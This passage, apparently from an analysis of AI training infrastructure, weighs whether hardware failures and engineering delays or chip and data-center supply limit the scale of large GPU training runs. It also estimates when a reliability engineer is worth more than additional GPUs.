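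The strongest version of the claim that systems engineering sets the pace is that failures limit the size of a run. Engineers have kept raising that limit, so the largest companies need both chips and engineers to make their runs larger. For a team with a few hundred GPUs, failures are far too rare to limit the size of its runs.

Engineering problems also cause delays that goodput doesn't measure. Some of the bugs in the debugging accounts took days or weeks to find, and faster installation has brought some clusters into use months sooner. But for frontier models, the published cases are too few and too vague to show whether engineering problems or late chips usually cause the longer delay. The largest data centers take about two years to build, so a shortage of capacity can last much longer than any published search for a bug.

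On the largest clusters, one more good reliability engineer is probably worth more than the same money spent on chips. At Google's rental price, an engineer on a 110,000-GPU cluster would cover their cost by raising goodput 0.009 percentage points, but on 1,000 GPUs they would have to raise it by about one point. The advantage also shrinks as a team fixes the easy problems, and it can't continue once goodput is close to 100%. A company that already runs its cluster well would need more chips to keep growing at anything like the current rate.
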